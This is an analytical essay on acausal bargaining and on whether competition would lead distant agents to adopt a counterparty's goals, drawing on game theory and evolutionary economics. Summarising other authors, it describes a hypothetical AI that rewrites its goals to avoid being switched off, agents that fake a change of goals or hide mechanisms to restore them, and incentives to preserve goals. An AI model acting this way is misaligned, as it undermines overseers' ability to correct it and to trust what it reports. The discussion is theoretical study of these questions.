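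Treutlein proves that the Nash solution can be an equilibrium for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about others. But the proof also covers every other outcome that gives each type at least what it would get if all players served only their own values. This is another folk theorem, so it also leaves open which outcome the players would choose. Economists have other rules, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most that each player could hope for. Treutlein considers it less suitable for ECL, but he does not know how much agents would lose if they chose different rules.

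The disagreement point is also uncertain, because there are no talks whose breakdown would define it. Treutlein's main candidate is the outcome in which every player serves only its own values. He also considers an outcome in which players choose threats to improve their bargaining position, though he doubts that threats are relevant to ECL.

#### How gains fall with belief

Treutlein reproduces Armstrong's double decrease in a model with two types of player, equally common overall. Each player assigns probability b to any other player being of the other type. If utility is the square root of resources, the Nash solution improves on acting alone by a fraction √(1 − 2b(1 − b))/(1 − b) − 1.

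Treutlein then replaces the square root with a logarithm, following Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia" model. The table gives the gains calculated from Treutlein's formulas, assuming a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Belief in the other type (b) | Gain with square-root utility | Gain with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

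An agent with logarithmic utility that already has a great deal gains very little by spending more on its own goals, so even an unlikely partner is worth helping. The double decrease therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish.

#### Why a subgroup may leave

Another of Treutlein's examples has three players, each of whom can produce 3 units of utility for itself. Each of the first two could instead produce 2.5 for itself and 2.5 for the other, or 2 for each of the three players. The third can produce at most 0.5 for each of the others. The Nash solution gives the players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so the largest payoff goes to the player who contributes least. If the first two ignore the third and help only each other, they get 5 each and the third gets 3.

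Treutlein proves that if utilities add up across universes, there is always a division that no subgroup wants to leave. But that division may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another example, three players get 5, 5 and 15 when each serves only its own values. The first two can raise their payoffs to 8 each by pursuing a goal they share. The third player, which had been benefiting from their separate projects, then drops to 5. No compromise can satisfy all three, because the pair can always get 8 each by leaving and the third player will not accept less than 15.

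### How predicting well can weaken a bargainer

The player who gives way in a bargain is sometimes the one who knows more. In a game that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) takes from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player collects her own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

One player is a human who knows that her opponent can predict her number perfectly and will choose whatever pays it best. She writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, because that gets it $1 and any other number would get it nothing.

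For any number n up to 9 that the human writes, the predictor does best by writing 10 − n. Its number depends on hers and not the reverse, so she chooses the division for both of them. She cannot predict its number by simulating it, but she doesn't need to, because she knows how it responds.

The prediction does not have to be perfect. Suppose the predictor foresees her number with probability a and otherwise writes 5. Writing 9 earns her $9a on average and writing 5 earns her $5, so she should write 9 if a is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

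The predictor is in a weak position because the human knows it will yield to what it foresees. If she believed that it would write 5 whatever she wrote, she would write 5 too. An updateless predictor might adopt that policy, but it would get nothing against opponents who wrote 9 anyway. If a fraction f of opponents recognise the policy and write 5, while the rest write 9, the policy earns 5f dollars on average. Yielding every time earns $1, so the policy is better only if f is above one in five.

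### Commitment races

If the first player to fix her demand wins, everyone has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose by consequences may want to commit as early as possible, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. These agents do not care whether someone's past malice created their current options, so they will give in to a bully who committed first if giving in is now their best option.

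Agents with no contact have no shared clock to show who committed first, so the advantage depends on the order in which each agent reasons. An agent gains it by fixing its demand before working out what the other will demand, much as the human does by writing 9.

The updateless reply is that agents don't need to hurry to commit. An agent can learn what it likes first, then do what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, disregarding any information that would have weakened its position. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that never considered some other impartial division, if agents can reason this way and convince others that they do.

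But if two updateless agents both disregard what they learn about each other's demands, they are playing Chicken simultaneously. With the payoffs above, a driver expects to do better by daring if she thinks the probability that the other will swerve is above 5/6. Suppose each driver starts out 90% sure that the other will swerve. Given that prior belief, daring has an expected value of 3.6 and swerving 2.8, so both dare. Each gets −9 because her prior belief was wrong.

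A common answer is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and argues that it prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the other agent adapts its demand to the policy. He finds neither plausible. Agents that endorse the same decision theory may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts, so one agent making a fair demand need not mean that another will. An agent that refuses to adapt its own demand also should not be confident that its counterpart will adapt.

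Strong correlation between agents restrains greed. In the ten-dollar game, an agent facing an exact copy does best to write 5, because if it writes 9, the copy does too. But an agent that expects others to concede has an incentive to weaken this correlation by making its demand depend as little as possible on reasoning it shares with them. Its help must still depend on the other agent's help, or the other would have no reason to help. It only has to stop the other's view of fair terms from influencing its demand. DiGiovanni expects extreme demands to be less common than fair ones, because fewer agents will accept them, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall.

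### Making disagreement less costly

Even if agents can't agree on who should give way, they may be able to make a clash less harmful. A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it benefits at least one agent and harms none. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a commitment that achieves this however the agents would have played the original game, so they can accept it without agreeing on how they would have played.

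Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct one for Chicken. They give the second driver a third option, conceding, which yields 8 to the first driver and 0 to her. She would never choose it on her own, since swerving always pays her more. Before playing, both drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the slips determine what they do:

- If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of her 8, leaving them with 5 and 3.
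- If the first writes "swerve" and the second "dare", the second concedes and receives 5, leaving the first with 3.
- If both write "swerve", the second concedes and receives 4, so each has 4.
- If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2 each.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so neither driver is worse off than before, whatever the outcome. The incentives also stay the same, so a driver should still write "dare" only if she thinks the probability that the other will write "swerve" is above 5/6. Drivers who would have dared before will therefore presumably write "dare" now, but each will lose 2 instead of 9 if they clash.

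The arrangement doesn't settle who dares and who swerves, and two overconfident drivers still end up with the worst outcome. It also requires a joint binding commitment, which distant agents cannot make. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that players can verify afterwards, but agents that never meet cannot verify them even then. The closest fit is the "renegotiation" in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each player's program works out what their default programs would do together, and if the result would be wasteful, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both. This works only if both players have chosen programs that renegotiate.

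DiGiovanni shows, using a similar proposal of Yudkowsky's, that an agent may have a reason to refuse. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, when two agents' demands conflict, each moves through a series of offers that are a little worse for both, until they meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than a fight. Neither gains by starting with a greedier demand. But an agent that is confident its opponent will back down may decline to take part, because once a fight is ruled out, the opponent can safely demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would be hard to verify what it would have demanded otherwise. DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements the closest thing to a solution he knows of, though "not a slam dunk".

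In all these cases, the agents that give way change what they do but keep their goals. The predictor that writes 1 still wants as many dollars as it can get, and Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob because the deal brings her 11.3 instead of 10. In Treutlein's model, the players may all maximise one common sum and so behave as if they shared a goal, but each joins only because its own utility function favours the deal. If Alice learned that Bob did not exist, she would go back to spending everything on herself. An updateless Alice might still keep to the deal, but she too would have chosen that policy to serve her own goals.

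## Whether competition rewards agents that share the counterparty's goals

Alice can trade with Bob and keep her own goals because he wants only a share of her resources. Now suppose many others could help Bob just as well as Alice, and he will help only one partner in return. Alice could offer him more to compete. If Bob favours partners who care about the same things as he does, she might also do better by coming to want what he wants.

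### Service, adoption and filtering

An agent performs a *service* when it works toward the counterparty's goals in return for something while keeping its own goals. *Acausal trade barriers*, a forum post, gives an example with two AIs that have no causal contact. Clippy values only paperclips, and Stapley values only staples. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. They reason in the same way, so each makes ten for the other, even though neither values what it makes.

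*Adoption* means replacing one's own goals, or those of one's successors, with the counterparty's. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it would break the promise once it was safe. Instead, it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they switched it off. Because the change is real, the AI no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

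*Filtering* changes which goals are common without changing any agent's goals. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum essay on space-faring civilisations, discusses selection for "grabby" values, which lead their holders to expand. Civilisations with these values end up occupying more of space than others, even if they never persuade anyone to adopt them.

Service does not change any agent's goals. If competition for a distant counterparty's favour changes what agents want, it must do so through adoption or filtering. The following argument concerns adoption.

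### The argument in five premises

No published work seems to make the whole argument that such competition pushes agents to adopt the counterparty's goals. The five premises below are a reconstruction:

1. A counterparty rewards agents that it predicts will act in its favour.
2. More agents want the reward than can have it.
3. The counterparty rewards agents for sharing its goals, and not only for serving them.
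4. It can tell agents that have adopted its goals from agents that only pretend to.
5. Agents can change their goals and, by the standard of their present goals, should.

If all five are true, an agent that keeps its own goals loses the reward to a rival that adopts the counterparty's goals. Adopting those goals would then be the better policy even when judged by the agent's original goals.

Miller and colleagues come closest to the last three premises, but they write about agents that meet and can partly observe one another's goals. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) deals with influence over places the influencer cannot reach. Bostrom's "cosmic host" is whatever beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, simulators or gods. They can influence people beyond their control by acting on something those people care about elsewhere,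 in a way that depends on how they expect those people to behave. Bostrom concludes that humanity has both prudential and moral reasons to build superintelligent AI that respects the host's norms.

Bostrom's good cosmic citizen comes closer to serving the host's goals than to adopting them. It cooperates and respects the host's preferences, but the norms may allow it to spend some of its resources on its own purposes. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch is more cautious still. He thinks acausal considerations mostly push a little further towards values that are already widely agreeable, such as nonviolence, which is very different from adopting one partner's goals.

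### Whether there is a contest

The first premise is true of some possible counterparties, but Armstrong's double decrease makes the reward small if the counterparty is unlikely to exist. Some civilisations would offer nothing. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a forum post about Bostrom's argument, describes civilisations that don't care what happens elsewhere, others that hide for fear of attack, and others that lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computation. It also warns that radically different minds may model one another badly, so their choices would be only weakly correlated.

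It is less clear that agents would have to compete. In Armstrong's rooms model, helping one partner makes it no harder to help another, so the partners do not compete for help. They would compete if the counterparty had a fixed budget or would help only one of them.

A large universe contains more counterparties as well as more agents who want their favour, so its size doesn't guarantee that agents outnumber the available rewards. An agent that one counterparty passes over may be another's first choice, and counterparties might even compete for agents. The strength of the competition depends on the ratio of agents to counterparties, which nobody knows.

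### An auction for the counterparty's favour

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *n* rivals each have 1 unit of resources. The counterparty will spend 0.5 units on the goals of whichever rival it predicts will give the most to the counterparty's goals. Assume for now that a unit does equally well for a rival's goals whoever spends it, so the reward is worth 0.5 to the winner.

If only the winner has to give up what it bid, bids rise to 0.5 and stop there, because winning with a higher bid is worse than losing. A rival that could win with a bid of 0.4 would gain 0.1, so another rival offers 0.41, and this continues until there is nothing left to gain. The counterparty ends up with the whole gain, but the winner still keeps half its unit.

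Giving up everything makes sense for an agent only if, by its original goals, the reward is worth at least as much as what it gives up. This is possible if the counterparty is much better placed to serve those goals. Stapley can make five paperclips with half its capacity, while Clippy can make only one with all of its own. Several rivals like Clippy would each bid everything they had, but they would be offering Stapley a service in exchange for paperclips, not sharing its goals.

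Distant rivals usually can't arrange for only the winner to spend resources, because each must spend its own without knowing whether the counterparty has favoured it. Economists call a contest in which the losers also spend their resources an *all-pay auction*, and use it to model lobbying and research races.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out how people bid when everyone knows what the prize is worth to each bidder. No set of fixed bids is stable, because a rival could beat the highest bid by offering slightly more, so bidders choose their bids at random. If the prize is worth the same to everyone, the bids add up on average to the value of the prize, and each bidder expects to gain nothing. With a prize of 0.5 and n bidders, the average bid is 0.5/n. The table also gives the average winning bid when all the rivals follow the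 same strategy.

| Rivals | Average bid | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

More competition makes the typical rival give less. With ten rivals, about half the bids are below 0.001, because most rivals are unlikely to win and a few bid heavily.

Differences between rivals weaken the contest further. Suppose the favour is worth 0.5 to one rival, 0.3 to a second and less than 0.3 to everyone else. By the formulas of Baye and colleagues, the first then gives 0.15 on average, the second gives 0.09, and the rest give nothing. The counterparty receives 0.24 in total instead of 0.5. All these results also rest on the assumption that the counterparty can foresee the outcome of each rival's random choice. If it can't, it doesn't know who will give the most.

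#### Rivals that reason alike

Rivals bid for a distant counterparty's favour only if they follow a decision theory that treats a prediction or a correlation as a reason to act. The same theory applies to how they treat one another. If ten rivals are certain to make the same bid, each has a one in ten chance of winning, however high the bid, so they all prefer to bid no more than the counterparty's minimum. If there is no minimum, each expects to gain 0.05.

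The counterparty could respond by setting a minimum offer. Ten identical rivals would each be willing to offer up to 0.05, which would give the counterparty the same total of 0.5 as the auction. It would then face the same bargaining problem as before, because it would have to persuade them that it would refuse a lower offer.

Correlation between rivals' choices discourages large raises much more than small ones. Suppose two rivals each choose between the minimum bid and a slightly higher one, and each makes the same choice as the other with probability p. Winning is worth 0.5. A rival that stays at the minimum wins half the time if the other also stays and never if the other raises, so staying is worth 0.25p. Raising by 0.01 is worth 0.5 − 0.25p − 0.01, so staying is better only if p is above 0.98. For a raise of 0.1, p only has to exceed 0.8. Exact copies would therefore not compete, but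 rivals that are merely similar might push each other's bids up in small steps.

### Why a trader would pay for shared goals

So far the rivals have competed by giving more resources. Competition would lead them to adopt the counterparty's goals only if the counterparty preferred a rival that shares those goals to one that gives just as much but has different goals. There is good reason to doubt this, because an agent that already shares the counterparty's goals will serve them without a reward, so a counterparty that is trading has no reason to offer one.

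Gains from trade come from differences. Suppose that Clippy stops valuing paperclips and takes up staples instead, while the two AIs' abilities stay the same:

| Arrangement | Paperclips made | Staples made |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 | 1 |
| Each serves the other | 10 | 10 |
| Clippy adopts Stapley's goal and gets no reward | 0 | 11 |
| Clippy adopts Stapley's goal and Stapley still makes paperclips | 10 | 10 |

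Once Clippy has adopted Stapley's goal, it makes ten staples whatever Stapley does. Stapley can then stop making paperclips and make a staple for itself. This outcome is worse for Clippy's old goal than no trade.

Distance makes it even harder to reward a convert. A nearby ally could give Clippy money or machinery to use for their common purpose, but a counterparty with no causal contact can only act in its own part of the world, in ways that Clippy values. If Clippy now values only staples, the only reward Stapley can offer is to make staples, which Stapley wanted to do anyway.

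A convert is also in the position of the unconditional cooperators that PrudentBot exploits, because its help is never at risk.

The counterparty could avoid this by rewarding the decision to convert. Stapley might adopt a policy of making paperclips if it predicts that Clippy will switch to wanting staples and that Clippy would not have switched without this reward. An agent that wanted paperclips could then have a reason to convert. The policy is coherent, though Stapley would have to make paperclips that neither agent wanted any longer. Stapley gains ten staples and gives up the one it could have made for itself. Ordinary trade brings the same result, as the table shows, so Stapley has no reason to insist on conversion unless it values an agent that shares its goal more than one that only makes staples for it.

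### What a convert offers

An agent that shares its counterparty's goals may well be worth more to the counterparty than one that only does what the bargain requires. Someone may have to check that the second agent complies, while the first needs no monitoring and will also act well in cases that nobody foresaw when the bargain was made. People often choose partners on similar grounds. In an example from Miller and colleagues, two potential allies, Bill and Cindy, are alike except that Cindy puts slightly more weight on not betraying her friends, and most people would choose Cindy.

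Agents that can change themselves may face more of this pressure. Miller and colleagues compare such an agent to someone who, before going on a first date or standing trial, could cast a spell that everyone knew would force her to tell the truth. If she didn't cast it, others would trust her less than if the spell didn't exist.

An agent can become a reliable partner by valuing its promises, without sharing its counterparty's goals. It remains free to pursue its own goals with whatever it has not promised away. Cindy, for example, only has to care about not betraying her friends, and the spell makes its user honest without making her want what anyone else wants.

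Monitoring matters little in acausal bargaining because the counterparty cannot observe any of the agents. It has to rely on predictions, both for agents that share its goals and for those that only promise to serve them. If it can predict an agent's goals accurately, it can perhaps also predict whether the agent will keep a bargain. Agents that share its goals might still have an advantage, because one simple goal may be easier to predict than a long list of promised acts.

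Unforeseen cases are a stronger argument for rewarding converts. Suppose that a fifth of the opportunities to help are ones that no bargain covers, and that a servant's resources are wasted in those cases. If a servant and a convert each give 0.5 units, the servant provides 0.4 units of useful help and the convert provides 0.5, so the counterparty should prefer the convert. But the servant can make up the difference by giving 0.625 units, and will if the reward is worth that much to it. It could also promise to do whatever the counterparty would have wanted in cases the bargain leaves open. Adopting the counterparty's goals is then one way of making a better offer, and a servant with more to give can outbid a convert.

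Some counterparties may not want partners to adopt their goals. Bostrom describes parents who hope their child will take over the family farm and could inject a serum that guaranteed it, but who might refuse to do so out of respect for the child's autonomy. He uses the case to explain why a powerful being might hold back from intervening. A counterparty with the same scruple might prefer a partner that helps it willingly to one that has rewritten its own goals to win a reward.

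### Telling converts from pretenders

An agent that wants a reward for adopting its counterparty's goals would do best, by its present goals, to get the reward without adopting the new ones. Miller and colleagues point out that other agents should expect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. Agents that meet can show each other their source code, or let a program inspect it and report only their goals. They can also judge one another by their actions, since an agent that hides its goals by acting against its interests gives up some of what it wants.

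An agent that appears to have changed its goals might have hidden a mechanism to restore the old ones later. In the story, the AI can't rule out that its earlier self planted such a mechanism and gave it false memories, so it uses a lot of computing power to look for one. Other agents would fear the same thing, so changing its goals would do less to win their trust.

A distant counterparty can't inspect an agent's code or observe its behaviour, yet small differences in the agent's goals could matter a great deal to it, as *Acausal trade barriers* illustrates. The post changes the goal of Clippy, an AI that wants paperclips, so that Clippy subtracts the number of paperclips it would expect if nobody had ever switched it on. Its trading partner, Stapley, can't tell whether Clippy is on, so Stapley would have made its ten paperclips anyway, and they no longer count towards Clippy's goal. If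 the post changes Stapley's goal in the same way, trading becomes worth about 0 to each AI, while making one item for itself is still worth 1, so both stop trading. Each AI still wants more of its favourite item, and a stranger could easily mistake it for the version that trades. When a reader asked whether other agents could check which goal an AI had, the reply was that they could estimate a probability, as in all acausal trade.

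A counterparty that is unsure which agents have adopted its goals has to offer a larger reward. Suppose it classifies each agent correctly with probability a, and that the reward is worth R by the agent's original goals. An agent that converts gives up its whole unit and expects aR, while one that pretends keeps the unit and expects 1 + (1 − a)R. Converting is better only if R exceeds 1/(2a − 1), which is 1.25 when a is 0.9 and 5 when a is 0.6. No reward is large enough when a is 0.5, because the counterparty is then only guessing.

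The counterparty may also know only which kinds of agent exist, and so reward each agent as a typical member of its kind. An agent whose choice is no evidence of what the rest of its kind choose, like Armstrong's unusual human, could then keep its own goals and still be rewarded.

### Whether an agent should give up its goals

Even if a counterparty would reward converts and could recognise them, agents might refuse to convert. AI theorists usually hold that capable agents protect their goals. Stephen Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, repeats the reasoning that an agent is more likely to act for its present goals in the future if it still has them then. If Clippy considered switching to thumbtacks, it would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, because it would still have its original goal. Switching would usually lead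 to fewer paperclips.

The argument that agents will preserve their goals depends on the consequences of changing them, so it has exceptions. Omohundro gave three: an agent may care directly about what form its utility function takes, it may need the resources used to store the function, or it may gain from how others respond when it changes its goals. Miller and colleagues develop the third, saying that an agent should change its goals if and only if it expects this to serve its current goals better. This usually requires that the agent cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of its utility function.

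*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing AI goals that accept correction, defines the exception by comparing an agent's best actions with and without the assumption that changing its goal could never bring more value, judged by its present goal, than keeping it. If the assumption alters which actions are best, the goal gives the agent an incentive to change that goal.

Clippy's case illustrates the definition. If Stapley makes ten paperclips for anyone who makes staples, Clippy can get ten by making staples whether or not it converts, so the restriction changes nothing. If Stapley makes ten only for agents that convert, Clippy gets ten by converting and one otherwise. The restriction would reduce the ten to one, removing the reason to convert. An agent therefore has an incentive to adopt the counterparty's goals only if the counterparty responds to the goals themselves,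 and not just to what the agent does.

#### Keeping a bargain without changing goals

Most of the examples in Miller and colleagues' paper involve promises and threats that an agent would not otherwise carry out when the time came. The agent can bind its future self to them by changing its goals. Miller and colleagues note that a deeper analysis would have to consider which decision theory such agents follow, but they leave that question aside.

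In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an FDT agent pays the driver without adopting her goals. The agents best suited to trading without contact therefore have the least need to adopt new goals to seem trustworthy. An EDT agent refuses to pay, so it might benefit from changing itself, but it could change how it makes decisions and keep its goals.

#### Changes in other directions

Agents may also gain from changing their goals in ways unrelated to sharing the counterparty's. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents dividing $100, who get nothing if they fail to agree. If one knows that the other would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80, it will probably accept $20. If both agents were like this, they would both end up with nothing. An agent might likewise give itself a desire for revenge or a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail.

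The oddest example is a paperclip-maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It alters itself to hate green paperclips and lets this be known. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips, as its earlier self intended.

A series of goal changes can also leave an agent much worse off by its original goals. In another of their examples, a paperclip-maximiser and a thumbtack-maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that weights the two items equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, by their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips. The original paperclip-maximiser has made two voluntary changes, each reasonable by the goals it had at the time, and now wants to destroy paperclips.

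An agent that changes its goals to match a partner's could protect itself by accepting the first change only with a rule against any later change that is worse by its original goals. But the partner has less reason to trust an agent whose earlier goals make it easy to drop the partner's goals later. An agent that foresees this has a strong reason to offer a limited service instead. If it regrets the service, it loses some resources, whereas changing its goals can make its future self work against what it wants now.

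### When losing is fatal

Miller and colleagues expect agents to give up nearly all of their original goals in what they call a hyper-competitive environment. In such an environment, many agents compete for the resources they need to survive, any that fall slightly behind die, all have the same technology, and they do not agree to limit the competition. Suppose agents gain resources by giving more weight in their utility functions to influencing others. Agents that give influence less weight die out, and the weight that survivors give it approaches 100%. This process combines adoption, since agents rewrite their goals, with filtering, since agents that don't rewrite their goals die out.

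One author teaches the idea with a story about a starving city. A wizard offers to free 70% of the inhabitants from the need to eat, choosing those who have mutilated themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death. This is also an all-pay auction, but people will give almost anything to win because the prize is life.

A rival that fails to win a distant counterparty's favour loses only a possible benefit. In the auction above, it keeps whatever it didn't bid, and no competitor can take that away. The counterparty's choice therefore can't filter the losers out of the population. The counterparty could filter by multiplying agents with its own goals where it has control, perhaps in simulations, but that would not require any distant agent to adopt those goals.

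Agents can remain different even when competition is fatal. Miller and colleagues describe a population with aggressive and passive members. Aggressive agents do best against passive ones but waste resources fighting each other, so both types can persist. The *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, gives the example of plankton. They compete fiercely for resources in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has displaced all the others.

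## What happens to goals that other agents can see

Economists and biologists have studied in detail what happens to goals that other agents can see and respond to. Their models are the closest formal treatment of the five-premise argument, though nobody built them for that purpose. They describe agents that meet and affect one another's payoffs, so the results apply to distant agents only where they don't depend on that contact.

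### Owners who hire aggressive managers

In *strategic delegation*, someone chooses an agent with a different goal from their own to make a decision, because of how others will react to that goal. John Vickers showed in 1985 that the owner of a firm can gain this way. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd worked out how far each of two competing owners would make their agent's goal differ from their own.

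Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs c to make. Let M stand for the margin a − c. Each owner cares only about profit, but she hires a manager to choose the firm's output and can pay him for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager who is partly paid for sales gives less weight to costs, so he behaves as if each unit cost less than it does, by some amount s. Both managers know both contracts. The result follows in five steps:

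1. The first manager produces (M + s₁ − q₂)/2, where q₂ is the other firm's output. The second manager follows the same rule.
2. Solving the two rules together gives the first firm an output of (M + 2s₁ − s₂)/3. The price exceeds the true cost by (M − s₁ − s₂)/3, and the firm's profit is the product of these two amounts.
3. If both owners reward only profit, s₁ and s₂ are zero. Each firm produces M/3 and earns M²/9.
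4. If only the first owner rewards sales, she does best with s₁ = M/4. Her manager produces M/2 and his rival cuts back to M/4, so the firms earn M²/8 and M²/16.
5. If both owners reward sales, each does best with a quarter of what remains after subtracting the other's s from M. The two choices agree at M/5. Each firm then produces 2M/5 and earns 2M²/25.

With a = $100 and c = $40, M is $60 and the outcomes are as follows.

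| What the owners reward | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward only profit | 20 and 20 | $60 | $400 and $400 |
| Only the first rewards sales | 30 and 15 | $55 | $450 and $225 |
| Both reward sales | 24 and 24 | $52 | $288 and $288 |

Both owners would like to return to rewarding only profit, but an owner who did so alone would earn $256 instead of $288.

When a firm's owner gives her manager a goal that a rival can see, she chooses one that will make the rival respond in a way that helps her. Which goal does this depends on the market, and it need not be the rival's own. When firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners pay their managers to hold sales down. A rival that expects a high price raises its own, and both firms earn more than if their managers had pursued profit. Visibility therefore pushes an agent's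 goals towards the observer's only if the observer responds most helpfully to an agent that shares its goals.

The effect also depends on the managers' ability to respond. If owners knew demand exactly and could order a fixed output, the ordinary outcome of M²/9 each would be stable too, since nobody gains by trying to influence a manager who has no choice. With more firms, each owner has less to gain. By the same calculation, s falls from a fifth of the margin with two firms to about a hundredth with a hundred. This result concerns influence over rivals, whereas agents in the five-premise argument want to influence a counterparty that chooses among them. *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017) adds that the standard results may fail if managers negotiate over their pay.

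### Preferences that spread because others respond to them

When goals are visible, selection can filter them without any individual deliberately choosing a goal or changing what she wants. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists now call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In this approach, people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but the material payoff from their actions, such as food or money, determines how many successors inherit those preferences. A preference for something other than material payoff can still spread if it changes how others behave. In Güth and Yaari's example, players knew one another's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity survived.

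Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, illustrate the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. At first everyone wants only material payoff, so everyone defects. Then a few people appear who value mutual cooperation as if it were worth 7. They still defect against selfish people. But when two of them meet and recognise each other, neither wants to defect as long as the other cooperates. If they make up 1% of the population and cooperate with one another, their average material payoff is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01, while everyone else gets 1.

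Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied how such results depend on what people can see:

- If players see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would pay more if both players used it. Otherwise newcomers could treat strangers as everyone else does and do better among themselves.
- If players see nothing, a stable population must behave as selfish players would in equilibrium. A hidden preference cannot change how a stranger responds, so it brings no advantage.
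- If players occasionally see each other's preferences in full, even a very small chance of this can upset an inefficient outcome that would be stable without it.

A simple game shows how seeing other players' preferences could matter so much, even if it happens rarely. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. At first, everyone chooses B. Then newcomers arrive who choose A only when they meet each other and both players' preferences are revealed. They get 2 instead of 1 in those meetings and do as well as everyone else in the rest, so they have an advantage however rarely preferences are revealed.

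*A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if players' signals about each other's preferences are almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium stays stable, however often players receive those signals. (An equilibrium is strict if a player who changes strategy alone does worse.) A distant counterparty is probably closer to this case than to one where preferences are visible, because it has only a rough estimate of any agent's preferences. If its estimates were very accurate, the results for visible preferences would be the better guide.

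#### Visible bullies and visible altruists

Visible preferences can also reward aggression. Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull analysed a game in 1995 in which two players each fight or yield. In Alger and Weibull's version, two fighters get −1 each, two players who yield get 2 each, and a fighter who meets someone who yields gets 4 while the other gets 0. Selfish players yield when they can see that their opponent is a bully, meaning a player who always fights. Selfish players average 2/3 with one another, while a bully gets nearly 4 when bullies are rare. Bullies therefore spread until they make up 10/13 of the population, when both types average 2/13, or about 0.15. The predictor that wrote 1 in the ten-dollar game was vulnerable for the same reason, since its opponent knew that it would yield.

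Helmut Bester and Werner Güth found in 1998 that evolution can also favour altruism. In their game, a player who makes effort x while the other makes effort y gets (b − x)x + cxy, where c is between −1 and 1. If c is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. Preferences settle at a weight of 1 − c/2 on one's own payoff and c/2 on the other's. At c = 0.5, for example, a player cares about the other's payoff a third as much as her own. Her altruism raises her own payoff because even a selfish partner works harder alongside her.

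If c is negative, the weight on the other player's payoff is also negative, and the stable preference is spite. Bester and Güth had not allowed for spiteful preferences, so later authors pointed this out. The weight never reaches one half in this game, so even under the most favourable conditions a player's goals move only partway towards the other player's.

### When like meets like

Preferences can spread without being visible if their holders meet one another more often than chance would predict. Relatives and neighbours often do. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found which preferences are stable in that case. If π(x, y) is the material payoff from strategy x against strategy y, a person with these preferences maximises

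(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

The first term is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if the other person did what she does, an idea that resembles Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the second term.

Alger and Weibull proved that the stable value of κ equals the *index of assortativity*, σ. When people interact in pairs, σ is the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if people meet at random, and 1/2 among siblings if the type is an inherited dominant genetic trait.

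In the earlier game, each player either gives the other $3 or takes $1 for herself. Taking is worth $1 to her whatever the other does. Giving brings her nothing directly, but she would receive $3 if the other did the same, and she weights this possibility by κ. She therefore gives when 3κ exceeds 1, or when κ is above 1/3. Siblings with κ = 1/2 would give to each other, and strangers with κ = 0 would not.

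An EDT agent in the same game gives if it believes that giving raises the other player's probability of giving by more than 1/3. Evolution can therefore produce people who *act* as if their choices were evidence about others' choices. These people differ from selfish people in what they want, and they need not believe that their choices are evidence. How moral they become depends on how often they meet their own kind, not on the goals of someone who only observes them.

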